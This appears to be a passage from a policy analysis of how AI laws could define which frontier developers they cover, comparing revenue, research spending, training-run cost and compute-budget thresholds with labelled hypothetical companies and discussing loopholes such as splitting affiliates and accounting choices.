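The experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 were more sceptical about using company size to decide which companies to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold.

| Kind | Example for AI | Aim it suits | When a developer knows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
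| Developer | Number of employees | Sparing small companies | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute, or its price | Focusing on models that need a lot of capital | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Preventing misuse of a dangerous ability | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Limiting disruption from widespread use | After release |

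The working group advises lawmakers to start with the kind of threshold that fits their aim and then consider the practical problems. It finds evaluations and measures of impact promising but hard to apply. It considers general measures of company size a poor choice at present, for three reasons. Small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did. Leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may be small by conventional measures such as staff numbers. And huge companies in other industries could come under the law just for trying out AI. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for the time being.

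Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger largely avoids the last two problems because it counts only spending on AI. It would cover a laboratory with few employees and a huge budget, but not a retailer experimenting with a chatbot. It could still miss a company like DeepSeek.

### Three developers and four measures

The same company can look very different when measured by revenue, research spending, the cost of one training run or the yearly compute budget. Research spending includes salaries, data and experiments as well as compute. The cost of one run covers only the compute for a single model. The yearly compute budget covers all of a company's training runs and experiments. A law could also include the compute used to serve customers, but the example below leaves it out.

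The table's $500 million revenue threshold comes from SB 53, its $1 billion research spending threshold from Ball and Ramakrishnan, and its $100 million threshold for one training run from SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention compute spending as an alternative trigger but give no figure, so the $500 million compute threshold is invented, as are the three companies.

| Measure | Line | Large laboratory | Start-up without revenue | Carmaker with one modest model |
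|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $500 million | $20 billion: covered | $0: not covered | $40 billion: covered |
| Yearly AI research spending | $1 billion | $12 billion: covered | $1.2 billion: covered | $80 million: not covered |
| Cost of largest training run | $100 million | $800 million: covered | $30 million: not covered | $5 million: not covered |
| Yearly compute budget for AI development | $500 million | $8 billion: covered | $700 million: covered | $10 million: not covered |

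All four measures cover the laboratory, so they differ only in the other two cases. The start-up spends most of its money on experiments and many smaller training runs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, its largest run takes about 4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold in all three states. Only the research and compute budgets show that it works on the scale of a leading developer. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations the next year, its lack of revenue would still exempt it from the states' fuller duties.

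A revenue test alone would cover a carmaker because it sells a lot of cars. The state laws avoid this mistake by also requiring a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Tests based on research or compute spending avoid it only if the law defines that spending narrowly. If it included engine research and the cost of running a website, the carmaker could exceed both thresholds.

If a law applied only to companies with both high revenue and high research spending, it would miss the start-up. If either were enough, it would cover the carmaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid in which the law covers a whole company if any one of its models took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in compute to train. This would cover the laboratory's security practices and its smaller models, but not the start-up.

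### How late a revenue test can be

Anthropic's growth shows that a revenue test can miss a leading developer for a year or more. According to *Meet the Father of Claude*, an analysis by the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, two months before it released Claude 3. A $500 million test based on the previous year's revenue would have excluded the company throughout 2024. Annualised revenue reached $1 billion by the end of that year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, total 2024 revenue was about $370 million, and the test would have excluded Anthropic in 2025 too. That total is an estimate, and figures reported by Fortune imply only that it was below about $1 billion.

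By late May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion, about 540 times as high as in January 2024. Training compute that grew four- to fivefold a year would have increased only 25- to 43-fold over the same 28 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to change a company-based trigger much less often than a model-based one, because the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than their models. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't refute them, because a threshold that separates large companies from small ones has to rise only when it starts to cover companies that the legislature meant to exempt.

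A start-up may reach the $500 million revenue threshold fairly soon. In 2026, Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that this was hard to imagine. WIRED wrote that a handful arguably could, since developing a competitive model now takes billions of dollars.

Research spending identifies a new developer earlier than revenue does. The proposed wording covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on research in the last calendar year or plan to in the current one. However, a company that spent $1.6 billion between July and the following June, half in each calendar year, could stay below the threshold in both. Applying the threshold to any twelve-month period would solve this.

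Accounting choices could also affect whether a developer crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. If the law counts the full purchase when the company pays for it, the developer crosses the threshold immediately. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' useful life, only $300 million counts each year. A law would also have to specify how to value researchers' pay in company shares, and how to divide the cost of chips that train models at night and serve customers during the day. These questions would replace some of those about training compute, but accountants have more experience answering them.

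### Affiliates, investors and foreign companies

A group that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research could divide the work between two subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's obligations when the owners have abused its separate legal form, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies. Labour and banking law have tests for treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

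A legislature can write affiliates into the definition, as SB 53 does for revenue, instead of relying on the courts. But not every partner is an affiliate. Suppose a start-up spends $700 million and receives another $600 million of free compute from a cloud company that owns a small share of the start-up. The two companies aren't under common control, and the start-up's own spending stays below $1 billion. The law could prevent this by counting all the compute a developer uses at market prices, whoever pays for it. SB 1047 valued compute in much the same way.

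Foreign companies that don't publish accounts are harder to assess. For example, an outsider could not tell from DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 whether the company spent $50 million or $1 billion a year on research. Physical evidence can help. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that larger pre-training runs need huge amounts of compute and energy, which regulators can track to find out which companies are scaling up. This is much easier at home than abroad, and the evidence becomes less useful if developers make progress by means other than larger pre-training runs.

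A law could instead presume that any developer of a highly capable model is above the spending threshold unless it provides audited accounts. The EU court took a similar approach to Zalando's user count. A presumption would probably work for a company that wants to sell its services in the country, but it would have little effect on one that only publishes its model's weights and has no staff or property there.

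### Developers below the line

The most serious objection is that this trigger could miss small developers of dangerous specialised models. Biology models can need so little compute that their developers could fall below all four thresholds. Even a developer with a much larger budget might not be covered, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition includes only research aimed at models with a wide range of intellectual abilities. It could exclude a company that spends $2 billion on a model that only designs proteins.

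Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and write that they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. If only a few companies were involved, a separate law could cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack. In a note to the Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, they also allow for a trigger based on clearly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft it cautiously. Their main reply is that the leading companies would still need special rules because new risks will probably appear there first, which is a good reason to have an entity-based law but not to make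 it the only one.

Companies just below the threshold would also gain an advantage over those just above it. The size of the advantage depends on the duties. If reports and audits cost $5 million a year, they would add only 0.5 per cent to a $1 billion research budget. Few companies would limit their growth to avoid that. A duty to delay releases could cost far more. Lighter duties for smaller developers, as in the state laws, make the difference less abrupt.

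The choice of threshold can also favour companies already well above it. SB 53's first revenue test was $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure, which Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had given as an example, along with about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic was far above both that figure and the final $500 million, so the choice between them mattered mainly to smaller competitors. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose the figure for that reason, and the company had asked start-ups for their views.

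A more recent proposal in Lawfare would also regulate companies, but through an industry body. The body's rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body could presumably change its members' duties faster than a legislature. But someone would still have to define a frontier developer, and members might prefer a definition that burdened new competitors or left out their own affiliates.

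### Company finances on the four tests

Of the four measures, revenue is the least connected to risk, because it mostly reflects what a company sells. Research spending and the compute budget are better indicators of whether a company can build a leading model. They also fit risks such as theft and sabotage, where a company's conduct matters more than any one model. The cost of one training run has most of the weaknesses of training compute and also changes with chip prices. None of the four indicates whether a particular model is dangerous.

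Of the possible triggers, one based on company finances can apply earliest, especially if the law counts planned spending. It therefore suits duties that have to begin early, such as securing a laboratory against theft.

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to determine because companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities. Research spending is harder because the law has to separate AI research from other work. For the compute budget, it similarly has to separate development from serving customers. Calculating the cost of one training run requires a market price and a rule on which operations count.

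Outsiders can check the revenue of companies that publish audited accounts, but those accounts don't necessarily separate AI research from other spending. Private companies may publish neither figure. Cloud companies could confirm part of a developer's compute budget, as they could for a single training run. Without such checks, companies would largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Bommasani and colleagues warn against this, citing an earlier New York AI rule that left the decision to companies and had poor compliance. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand accounts from companies that claim to be below the threshold, as well as from those that admit they are above it.
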